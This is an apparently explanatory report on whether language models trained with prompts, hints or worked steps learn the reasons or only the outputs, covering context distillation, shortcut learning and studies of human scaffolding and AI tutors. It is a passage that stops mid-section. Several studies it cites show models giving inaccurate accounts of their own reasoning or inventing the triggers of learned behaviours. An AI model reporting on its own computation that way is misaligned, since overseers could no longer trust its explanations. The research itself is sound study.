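# Does Behavior Learned with Scaffolding Internalize the Reasons or Only the Outputs?

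## What does it mean to train with support and then remove it?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often train with help that they will not have later, such as a page of instructions before every question, a worked solution, or a hint. Developers remove this help after training, partly because processing long instructions on every request takes computing time, and partly because unsolved problems have no worked solutions to provide. The model may have learned the considerations that the help supplied, or only the habit of giving the answers that the help produced. Its answers to familiar questions would look the same in either case.

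A scaffold is any support that is present while a model trains, or while a person or another model writes its training data, but absent when people use the model. The word has a second meaning in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for software that developers build around a model so that it can plan and use tools. This software stays in place during use.

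### How a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. Fine-tuning continues from those weights with a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering customers politely. At both stages, developers supply examples instead of writing rules into the network, and the algorithm finds weights that fit those examples.

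The examples can come from another model. In distillation, a student model trains to imitate the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who needed as few as 1,000 outputs from leading models to fine-tune a highly capable one. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes context distillation, in which the teacher and student can be the same model. The teacher sees a prompt, the student doesn't, and training pulls the student's answers toward the teacher's. By the paper's definition, the student has internalized the prompt when it can use the prompt's information and behaves as though the prompt were still there. This definition doesn't specify how the student arrives at that behavior.

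Privileged context is information that the teacher is given and the student is not. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) treats ordinary distillation as the special case where this context is empty. The teacher can write the training text for the student to copy, or, in on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher scores each token. According to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), letting the student write is appealing because it then gets feedback on situations it actually reaches, which may include its own mistakes.

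A model in use meets inputs that were not in its training data. If they resemble the training cases, the model's score on a held-back sample of those cases is a fair guide to how it will do. If they differ systematically, the change is called a distribution shift, and test cases of this kind are called off-distribution. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gives an early example with BERT, a small language model by today's standards. BERT solved nearly all of a set of logic problems generated in one way, but its accuracy fell sharply on problems of the same task generated in another way. Training on both sets brought near-perfect scores on both, but accuracy dropped again after a slight change to one of the generators. BERT had apparently learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right outputs on the training cases but is not the intended rule and fails on other cases.

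### Instructions, reasoning steps and hints

Scaffolds differ in how much of the answer they give away. Instructions in a prompt, such as a tone, a safety policy, or a rule about refunds, apply to many questions but rarely contain the answer to any one of them. Charakorn and colleagues regard safety prompts as prime candidates for internalization, since otherwise they have to be included every time someone uses the model.

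Each set of written reasoning steps is specific to a single problem. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer, and a trace is one written instance. A student model may train on a teacher model's traces and then write its own. It may also train with the steps and later have to answer without them. In that case it has to use implicit chain of thought, doing all the intermediate work in its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes text.

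Hints and partial solutions also concern one problem at a time, but they range from a nudge to the whole answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) ranks them by how far they presuppose the solution. A plan gives the structure without the values. Hints that presuppose more are riskier because the student may memorize them and learn nothing. The same review borrows a test from robotics, which holds that privileged information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it perceives when acting alone. In practice, the types of support are not clearly separated. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists full reference solutions, feedback, instructions to be concise and cues about an image among its teacher contexts.

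### A refund rule that fits the data twice

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a chatbot whose prompt tells it to refuse refunds after 30 days, because by then the supplier no longer reimburses the shop. With each request, the chatbot sees an order record showing the days since purchase and whether a claim on the supplier is open or closed. The shop collects ten thousand of the chatbot's decisions, each a bare "approved" or "refused", deletes the prompt, and trains a student model on the requests and decisions. The supplier's deadline was 30 days throughout, so every order older than 30 days had a closed claim and every newer order had an open one.

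A student can fit these data by counting days, by reading the claim entry, or by combining the two. Later the supplier extends its deadline to 60 days, and an order comes in on day 45 with the claim still open. The last column adds the opposite change, in which a supplier cuts its deadline to 14 days.

| Rule the student learned | Day 20, claim open (training) | Day 45, claim closed (training) | Day 45, claim open (deadline extended) | Day 20, claim closed (deadline cut) |
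|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if over 30 days | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Refuse if the supplier will not pay | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Refuse if either is true | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Refuse only if both are true | approve | refuse | approve | approve |

All four students score 100% in training. Training scores only their outputs, so two rules that give the same output for every training request have exactly the same error. More requests from the same months would not separate them, and neither would a held-back test set from those months. The extension alone is not enough either, because a student that approves the day-45 order may be checking the supplier, or it may refuse only when both conditions hold. The shortened deadline is needed to tell which.

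The correct answer on day 45 is also not obvious. Read literally, the prompt requires a refusal, but the reason behind it supports approval. Most shop owners would probably want the approval, though some would want a phone call first. The prompted teacher might itself refuse, in which case a student that refuses has internalized the prompt perfectly by the behavioral standard but has still missed the reason. The robotics test also matters here, because if the order records had lacked the claim entry, the student could not have noticed the supplier's new deadline, whatever it had learned.

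In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, or did neither. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type. But when tested on strings such as ")(", where the counts match and the nesting fails, some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group went by the first symbol alone. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of a training run. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports similar results for grammar. Training error and ordinary test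 scores agreed across seeds, while accuracy on data unlike the training set swung up and down during some runs.

Since the training data fit both the general rule and the shortcut, something else must determine which one a model learns, and it isn't always the shortcut. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on patterns in which particular tokens tended to fill particular roles, then tested with those pairings reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and pairings that always held in training, the models failed the reversed test. Models with a larger vocabulary passed it however strong the pairings had been. Variety in the examples seems to have made the general rule easier to learn than a long list of associations, even when both fit the training data.

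### What "learning the reasons" can mean

To say that the refund student "learned the reason" could mean that its inner computation uses the reason, so that somewhere in its activations it works out whether the supplier will pay and uses the result. It could mean that the student learned the general rule and so decides correctly when the deadline moves. Or it could be about the student's stated reasons, and mean that it mentions the supplier when asked why it refused. Researchers call a stated reason faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. In language models, each of the three can occur without the others, though people tend to expect them together because they usually occur together in a competent shop assistant.

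A model can follow a correct general rule for arithmetic using unfamiliar inner steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) looks at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a stranger method in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. To find the month six months after August, the network turns August into 8, adds 6 and turns 14 back into February. It does the addition on sets of circles, each of which tracks the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. A student could therefore give the same answers as a teacher in every case without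 sharing any of the teacher's steps, and for many purposes that would be good enough.

A model can also follow a rule that it cannot put into words. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort strings of words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". On ten rules it exceeded 90% accuracy, including on inputs altered to trip it up, but it stated the rule correctly 0% of the time. GPT-3 is an old model, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites later work in which models could sometimes state rules they had learned from examples, an ability that training can strengthen. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), models correctly named a behavior they had acquired, such as switching to French, but often invented the condition that triggers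 it, which is the information needed to tell a student that counts days from one that checks the supplier.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a model on recipes in which a script had replaced five ingredients, including garlic and butter. No prompt mentioned a ban. After training, the share of the model's ingredient lists for new dishes that contained none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked what it would avoid, the model named only 0.16 of the five ingredients on average, down from 0.48 before training. This case is less clear than GPT-3's because the model had learned something closer to a general rule against writing those words than a rule about its own cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five for 36% of dishes, down from 93% before training.

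The reverse failure, in which a model states something correctly but doesn't act on it, is also common. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had seven models of the GPT-4o generation define 32 concepts, such as a rhyme scheme or the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time, but when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had just defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) finds a wider gap in a game where sellers compete over locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried it out only once in 135 judgments. The newer GPT-5-mini acted correctly more often, up to about 26% of the time under one style of prompt, so the gap varies with the model.

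Inner computation without the rule is the hardest combination to picture. A refund student might internally represent that the claim is open and still decide by the day count. The parentheses networks come close to this. Some of their components tracked violations of the nesting rule, yet when Li and colleagues disabled such components, they found that some types had been working against the rule. Most networks with these components did follow the rule, so the result is narrower than the refund case. It shows only that a relevant quantity can be present in a network without pushing the answer in the expected direction.

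### Reading activations and changing them

Probing is one of two techniques for detecting inner computation directly. A probe is a small model trained to read a given quantity, such as "claim open", from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. The probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a sensible baseline. Agarwal's best probe predicted which ingredients the model would leave out with 83.8% accuracy, but knowing how often the model avoided each ingredient already gave 77.4%.

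Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes it as three runs: on the original input, on a slightly altered input, and on the original again with some activations copied in from the altered run. If copying them changes the answer, that part of the network contributes to it. In a similar experiment, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

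## What happens when support is withdrawn from human learners?

Psychologists test what a pupil has gained from help by taking the help away and setting new problems. The kind of help that produces the best work during practice often does not produce the best results on this later test.

### Help that is meant to disappear

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced "scaffolding" as a term for teaching in 1976. They studied how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks, a task that was beyond them at first. The tutor simplified some parts and drew attention to others, but the children did most of the work.

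Other researchers tied scaffolding to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who never used the word. His "zone of proximal development" is the distance between the problems a child can solve alone and the harder ones the child can solve with help from an adult or a more able classmate. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, notes that Vygotsky described children who did equally well alone but differed in how much they could do with help. Vygotsky thought that what children could do with help mattered more for teaching than what they could do alone.

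*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen, 2010) reviews a decade of research and identifies three features of scaffolding. Contingency means that the tutor fits the help to what the learner can do at that moment, giving more when the learner struggles. Fading is the gradual withdrawal of help. Transfer of responsibility is the goal, with the learner eventually doing the task and judging whether it has gone well without the tutor.

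Belland (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds*, treats transfer of responsibility to the learner as the ultimate goal and fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, as only one proposed way to reach it. A tutor can withdraw help on schedule even if the pupil has not taken over any of the task. Belland (2017), in *Instructional Scaffolding in STEM Education*, adds that the learner has to participate meaningfully in the task and know what success looks like. If a tool does most of the work, the learner has less chance of gaining the skill.

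A calculator is not a scaffold on this view, because people go on using it. Pea makes the same distinction, and describes help that never fades as "distributed intelligence", shared between a person and a tool. A system prompt that is present in every request would not be a scaffold either.

Pea also worried that pupils might be "parroting" scientific thinking when they use science software that makes them fill in the right boxes, like Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. Pea said researchers had yet to test whether pupils would still separate an observation from an interpretation once the software was gone.

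### Practice scores and later scores

Such a test has to measure three things separately. Practice performance is how well people do with help. Retention is how well they later do the same task without it. Transfer is how well they do on a different task, which may be a close variant (near transfer) or one that needs the same principle in an unfamiliar form (far transfer).

A 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter made this separation central to research on movement. It covered experiments on feedback, such as telling people how far a movement missed its target. Many researchers had compared groups only during practice, while one group was still getting more feedback than the other. On later tests without feedback, the group that had received less sometimes did better. According to the reviewers' explanation, which became known as the guidance hypothesis, feedback steers the learner to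 the right movement on each attempt. But a learner who always gets feedback comes to depend on it and pays less attention to how the movement feels, which is the only information left when the feedback stops.

In 1990, Winstein and Schmidt taught people to move a lever in a set pattern. One group got feedback after every attempt, and the other got it after half of them, mostly early in practice. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but the half-feedback group did better a day later, when neither group got feedback. However, when Wulf, Shea and Matschiner taught people slalom movements on a ski simulator in 1998, frequent feedback led to better learning. A lever pattern may be simple enough for people to work out their own errors, while beginners on a ski simulator may need all the information available.

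Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and their colleagues applied fading to worked examples, which are problems printed with their full solutions. The learner first studies a complete solution, then a similar one with the last step missing, then one with the last two steps missing, and so on until only the problem remains. In 2002, in one school and two laboratory experiments, they compared this with the usual method of pairing a complete example with an unsolved problem. Fading improved near transfer, but the evidence for far transfer was weaker. Learners in the fading groups also made fewer errors during learning, which seemed to account for part of the benefit.

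A 2004 follow-up by Renkl, Atkinson and Große comes closer to explaining why fading works. It made no difference which steps the researchers removed first, but people learned most about the principles behind the missing steps. Having to supply a step apparently taught them more than reading it.

Micheline Chi's research on self-explanation supports the same conclusion. In 1989 Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved more problems had spent more of their study time explaining to themselves why each step followed. The study was small and correlational, so the better students may simply have been the kind who explain things. In 1994 Chi's group therefore asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a passage on blood circulation, while 10 others read it twice without being asked to explain. The explainers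 improved more from the test before reading to the test after it. In 2003 Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill combined self-explanation with the gradual removal of worked steps, asking learners to name the principle behind each step. The combination also improved far transfer.

All these learners could see a correct solution or text, including the reasons, but they differed in how much of the reasoning they had to produce themselves.

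### Mathematics practice with an AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils each received one of three kinds of mathematics practice. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

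The control group practiced with only their notes and textbook. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with the current problem already in its prompt. The third group had GPT Tutor, whose prompt also contained the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer. Each tutor group's score below is the control group's average plus that tutor's estimated effect.

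| Help during practice | Practice score (with help) | Exam score (without help) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse on the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice and about the same on the exam, so the tutor's hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain.

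GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers to the practice problems, so it might have harmed the pupils by teaching them bad methods. If so, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty logic. The researchers found no evidence of this, although those errors had lowered practice scores. Pupils had apparently copied the answers without learning even the mistaken reasoning. Their chat logs fit this account, since their most common message was "What is the answer?"

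Pupils in the GPT Base group did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those in the GPT Tutor group overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The exam came at the end of the same session and used similar problems, so it measured immediate near transfer rather than what pupils remembered a week later. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, since it had the right answers and withheld them from pupils. The error analysis suggests that the withholding mattered more, but no group used an accurate tutor that gave answers freely, so the experiment did not test this directly.

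In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the solution to each problem. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three, that group solved 57%, against 74% for a control group, and skipped more problems. Part of the gap may have come from the screening, because weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened 667 recruits with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

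In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't establish that asking for answers caused the drop. The participants were adults who could mostly do simple fractions already, and the session lasted only about 15 minutes. Some of the decline may come from lost practice, and some from annoyance at losing the assistant.

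*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and found that study time and learning both fell after ChatGPT appeared, though the study had no random assignment. Other experiments have found benefits. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17% on mathematics problems, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that an AI tutor improved learning among 334 university students preparing for an exam. So AI help doesn't always harm learning. The damage in the Turkish school probably depended on how easily pupils could get an answer without doing the work.

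### When fading makes little difference

There is surprisingly little evidence that fading improves learning, given how central it is to the theory. Belland reports a meta-analysis that pooled many studies of computer-based support in science, engineering and mathematics teaching. Such support raised learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The average benefit was 0.62 when the software faded its support and 0.46 when it neither faded nor added support, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also did not matter whether the software adjusted its help to the learner's performance, followed a fixed timetable, or let learners choose.

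This is weak evidence against fading. Only 12 of the 333 results came from software that used fading alone, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.87. Earlier, smaller analyses by the same group found that fading on a fixed timetable gave no reliable benefit. Belland suggested that researchers might do better to look at other features of support.

Classroom studies give some idea of why the averages are so unhelpful. *Fading distributed scaffolds* (Martin, Dornfeld Tissenbaum and colleagues, 2018) followed two teachers who used the same science workbook. Its early experiments gave pupils hypotheses to choose from, and later ones had them write their own. One teacher kept checking what her pupils understood and gave extra help where they needed it, even after the workbook had stopped doing so. Her pupils' scores held steady, while those of the other teacher's pupils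 fell significantly as the printed support faded. With only two teachers, other differences between the classes could explain the result, but it fits the original idea that support should be withdrawn only when the learner is ready.

Tailoring help to the learner doesn't always make it more effective. In a 2015 study of lessons on the European Union, van de Pol, Volman and colleagues found that closely tailored help raised achievement more than less tailored help did, but only when pupils worked alone for long stretches between teacher visits. When the teacher came often, less tailored help worked better.

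### How far the comparison carries over to a network

Some of this applies almost directly to neural networks. If a hint in the input gives away the answer, a network can eliminate its training error by copying the hint, so nothing pushes it to learn how to work the answer out. The GPT Base pupils were in a similar position. Developers also use schedules that resemble fading, giving fewer hints as training proceeds or deleting written reasoning steps a few at a time. For networks trained this way, as for the pupils, a high score with support is weak evidence of how well they will perform without it.

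Other parts of the human research have no clear counterpart in machine learning. Frustration may make a person do badly after losing help, but it is an unlikely explanation for a drop in a model's score. Psychologists wait a day or a week before testing because by then people have lost some of what they could do right after practice. A network's weights don't change while it sits unused, so the same delay would make no difference. Training on a fixed set of examples also rarely provides contingent help, since nobody checks what the network has grasped before showing it the next example. On-policy distillation comes somewhat closer, because the teacher model responds to text that the student model has written.

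The comparison is weakest for context distillation. A pupil with a tutor knows that the help is there, can try the problem first, and can ask why a step is right. The student model in the refund example never saw the prompt, so it can't have become dependent on it. It is more like a new employee who studies ten thousand old refund decisions with no manager to ask about them. Because the model already works without support, withdrawing support would not expose a wrong rule, but testing it on an order that is 45 days old with the supplier's claim still open might.

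## How does context distillation put a prompt's effect into the weights?

In context distillation, the student never sees the prompt, so it can learn about the prompt only from the teacher's answers or output probabilities.

### From a prompt to training data

*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) splits the process into two steps. First, a developer gathers questions, which another model can write, and the teacher answers each one with the prompt or document in its context. Then the developer trains the student to give the same answers from the questions alone, as the shop did with its refund decisions.

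The student often starts as an exact copy of the teacher. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, where two models with different weights are given the same question. Here only the inputs differ at first, so any difference between the two models' answers comes from the prompt. To reduce this difference, the developer can train all of the student's weights, or keep them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model.

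### Measuring the gap with KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are. If x is the question, c is the prompt, T is the teacher's probability and S is the student's, then

KL(T ‖ S) = sum over all tokens of T(token | x, c) × ln [ T(token | x, c) / S(token | x) ]

Suppose that for some order the prompted teacher gives "refused" a probability of 90% and "approved" 10%, while the untrained student gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. When the student reaches 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It is zero only when the student matches the teacher. The training loss averages the divergence over the tokens of each answer and over the training questions.

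Many developers train the student only on the words the teacher chose, usually with a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the student gives those words a high probability. Averaged over enough sampled answers, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant that the student can't affect, so the same student minimizes both losses. With one sampled answer per question, though, cross-entropy gives much noisier information about the teacher's probabilities.

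The formula above is the forward KL divergence, which weights each gap by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL divergence swaps T and S, so it weights each gap by the student's probability. A perfect copy scores zero on both, and the choice matters only when the student falls short. In this invented case, the prompted teacher is refusing a refund and can open its reply in two equally good ways:

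| First word of the reply | Teacher | Narrow student | Broad student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 49% | 96% | 33.3% |
| "Unfortunately" | 49% | 2% | 33.3% |
| "Approved" | 2% | 2% | 33.3% |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favors the broad student, which covers both ways of refusing but approves a third of the time. Reverse KL favors the narrow student, which has lost one of them but almost never approves. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) use reverse KL in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, arguing that forward KL leads small students to spread their probability too widely and make things up.

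### Who writes the answers

In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answers and the student is trained to continue the teacher's text. After training, the student has to continue its own text instead, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. On-policy training avoids this because the student writes the answers during training and the teacher only scores them.

On-policy training helps little on problems the student consistently fails. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with off-policy training on mathematics problems. On-policy training worked better where the student already succeeded more than 60% of the time. But on problems where the student had failed in all 128 attempts, off-policy training brought large gains and on-policy training almost none, because the teacher can comment only on what the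 student writes, and the student never wrote anything close to a solution.

A second experiment by Hao and colleagues used invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers from 4 to 32 tokens long. Off-policy training taught answers of all lengths quickly, while on-policy training taught the short ones first and the longest last, apparently because the student had to get the start of an answer right before the teacher's corrections to the rest were useful. Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the teacher rewrites only the faulty part of the student's own answer.

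### From one long prompt to documents and skills

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 made-up conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Fine-tuning a model on the text of this prompt has a different effect from giving the model the prompt. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that texts tend to look like the list, and doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

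The researchers instead ran their largest model, with the prompt, over general text and questions from Stack Exchange. They stored the model's 50 most likely tokens at each position, along with their probabilities, and trained models to match those probabilities without the prompt. The distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many tests, although people who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

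Snell and colleagues extended the method to instructions, explanations and reasoning steps. On ten language tasks, the student without instructions scored 9.0 before distillation on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. After distillation it scored 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher with instructions. In another experiment, the teacher and student had the same prompts, except that the teacher's also explained why the example answers were right or wrong. The student tended to improve more on tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75.

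The researchers first trained a small model on 500 worked addition examples so that it could add by writing out the steps. They then deleted the steps from its output and trained a student model on the final answers. The student's accuracy on eight-digit sums without written steps rose from 0% to 95%. Two other ways of training on the same data reached 72% and 61%.

In 2026, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research combined on-policy training with reverse KL. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without a prompt written for the task and 66.4% with it. Without the prompt, the model scored 71.0% after off-policy distillation and 76.3% after on-policy distillation. With a safety prompt, the two methods scored almost the same on that model, at about 83%. The researchers also distilled notes that a model had written for itself after solving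 mathematics problems, which raised accuracy on new problems from 75.0% to 79.7%.

Charakorn and colleagues distinguish between internalizing a passage for one question and internalizing it for any question. They scored student models relative to a model that could read the passage. A student trained on the test question itself reached 98.8% of that model's score. Students trained on 20 other questions about the passage reached 50.6%, and students trained on 100 other questions, which took more than ten minutes of preparation per passage, reached 65.0%. The first student only had to store one answer, so its high score is not evidence that it had learned the passage.

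Their own system uses a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter for the student in under a second. The system reached 86.6% on the same test. The second network had trained on about 3 million texts, most with ten questions each, and this variety may have substituted for a much longer list of questions about each new passage.

In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent can load a "skill", a package of instructions for a job such as debugging. Of 3.35 million records of agents at work, only 3.2% included an agent loading a skill and then continuing with the task. They selected about 10,000 good examples from these and deleted the request for the skill, the text that came back and any remarks about it, but kept the actions that followed. They then trained students on those actions with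 cross-entropy.

The students then continued 348 tasks without the skills. A judge model rated the work of an 8-billion-parameter student 54% higher on average than that of the original model. For a 72-billion-parameter student the gain was 16%, or 25% with twice the training data. But the students also became less likely to load skills they did need, such as instructions for a private system. The rate at which the smaller student loaded them fell from 50% to 13%. Mixing some unedited records into the training data restored this rate but reduced the gains to 43% for the smaller student and 7% for the larger one.

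### What a perfect score leaves undecided

Like the refund shop's training score, the KL loss depends only on outputs, so it can't distinguish between two internal computations that produce the same probabilities. This is true for both forward and reverse KL, regardless of who writes the answers.

Training on full probabilities can still rule out some shortcuts that training on single answers can't. Suppose two orders are both 20 days old, but one claim is "open" and the other is "open, under review". The teacher approves both, with 98% probability for the first and 85% for the second. The probabilities differ because the claim entry affects the teacher, so a student that only counts days cannot match both. But if the teacher's probabilities depend only on the day count, matching them doesn't train the student to consider the supplier.

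In an experiment by Charakorn and colleagues, a version of their system trained on the teacher's probabilities did better than one trained on single words. Halfway through training, the first scored 81.9% on reading questions and the second 76.3%. The gap was wider on a task unlike anything in training, in which the system had to store the question in the weights and then read the passage as normal. On that task, the first version recovered 38.5% of the correct words and the second 23.5%.

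Even a student with zero loss can go wrong on inputs that never came up in training, such as the day-45 order with an open claim. Training changes the student's answer to such an order, because all inputs pass through the same weights, but the loss doesn't determine the direction of the change. The document system, whose training questions always concerned the stored text, illustrates the risk. When the stored text was "You are a useful assistant" and the questions were about something else, the system scored 0.10, while the original model with that sentence in its prompt scored 0.20. Ordinary distillation on ten questions produced no such drop.

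The student may learn more than the loss requires. If it starts as a copy of the teacher, it already contains whatever mechanisms the teacher uses to follow the prompt. A small change that activates these mechanisms without the prompt may be easier to find than a new set of habits. This is a conjecture, and either outcome would satisfy the training objective. The objective also doesn't constrain how the student behaves when the prompt is present, and *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that restoring the prompt lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 setups.

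### Evidence beyond copied answers

Most of the reported tests use new questions of the same kind as the training questions, so a student that had learned a good shortcut would also pass. Ye and colleagues report "out-of-distribution" results, but these test for forgetting. For example, after distilling a safety prompt, they checked whether the student could still answer medical questions. A student could pass this test regardless of what it had learned about safety.

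Higher accuracy isn't good evidence that the prompt's content reached the weights. The medical student model scored ten points higher than its own prompted teacher, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain its score. Hao and colleagues tested this more directly with mathematics problems. The student gained 10.6 percentage points when the on-policy teacher's prompt included correct solutions, and 17.5 when it included only an instruction to be brief. Giving the teacher solutions to unrelated problems also helped. The instruction to be brief made the teacher's probabilities more concentrated, and the student may have improved because its own probabilities became more concentrated too.

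The explanation experiment by Snell and colleagues has a similar gap. Explanations improved the teacher's answers, and a student that copied better answers would improve on the same tasks whether or not it had absorbed the explanations. Their addition result is stronger evidence, because the student solved sums it had not seen. A different model, trained the same way, also improved on short word problems about adding turkeys, from 17% to 30%. But that model reached only 17% on eight-digit sums, so it had learned addition much less thoroughly than the first student.

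In the agent study, 120 of the tested skills were absent from the training data, so the student can't have copied their instructions. The judge still preferred the student's work in 82% of the cases involving those skills, about the same as overall. The student may have learned procedures that carry over between jobs, or just a generally better way of working. Liu and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same records with the skills left in, and its rating rose by only 16%. That model kept requesting skills that the test withheld, which probably used up some of its limited turns. The tests also replayed recorded tool results, so they did not establish whether the students could finish the jobs.

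The test closest to the refund problem is a small one from 2022, in which Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks a number. The teacher saw the full instructions, while the student saw only the number and the text to classify. In one version of the training, each number always came with its own kind of text, so a student could ignore the number and recognize the task from the text. In the other, every number came with every kind of text.

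| Training data | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Each number with its own kind of text | 68% | 61% |
| Every number with every kind of text | 70% | 16% |

The two students behave almost the same when given the right number. When given the wrong one, the first mostly kept doing the task that the text suggested, whereas the second had learned to use the number. Their training data differed only in how the inputs were paired. The refund shop could similarly invent orders in which the claim closes early or stays open late, and ask the prompted teacher to decide them. This would help only if the teacher based its decisions on the reason behind the 30-day rule.

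## What happens when the removed prompt comes back?

If a student has learned everything useful in a prompt, restoring the prompt should change its answers very little. Wang and colleagues call this property context invariance and tested it by distilling prompts into students and then putting the prompts back.

### Students that do worse with their own instructions

The experiments covered 14 combinations of tasks and models. Eight used system prompts for answering medical questions or spotting harmful content. Four used advice on two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and two used general guidance on solving mathematics problems. The student models learned through on-policy distillation without the prompt, and were then tested on the same questions with and without it.

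The researchers took the answers that were right without the prompt and measured how many of them became wrong with it:

harm = P(wrong with the prompt | right without it)

If a student answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the prompt, and 8 of those 80 answers become wrong when the prompt returns, harm is 10%. Harm is still 10% if the prompt also corrects 8 other answers, so that accuracy stays at 80%.

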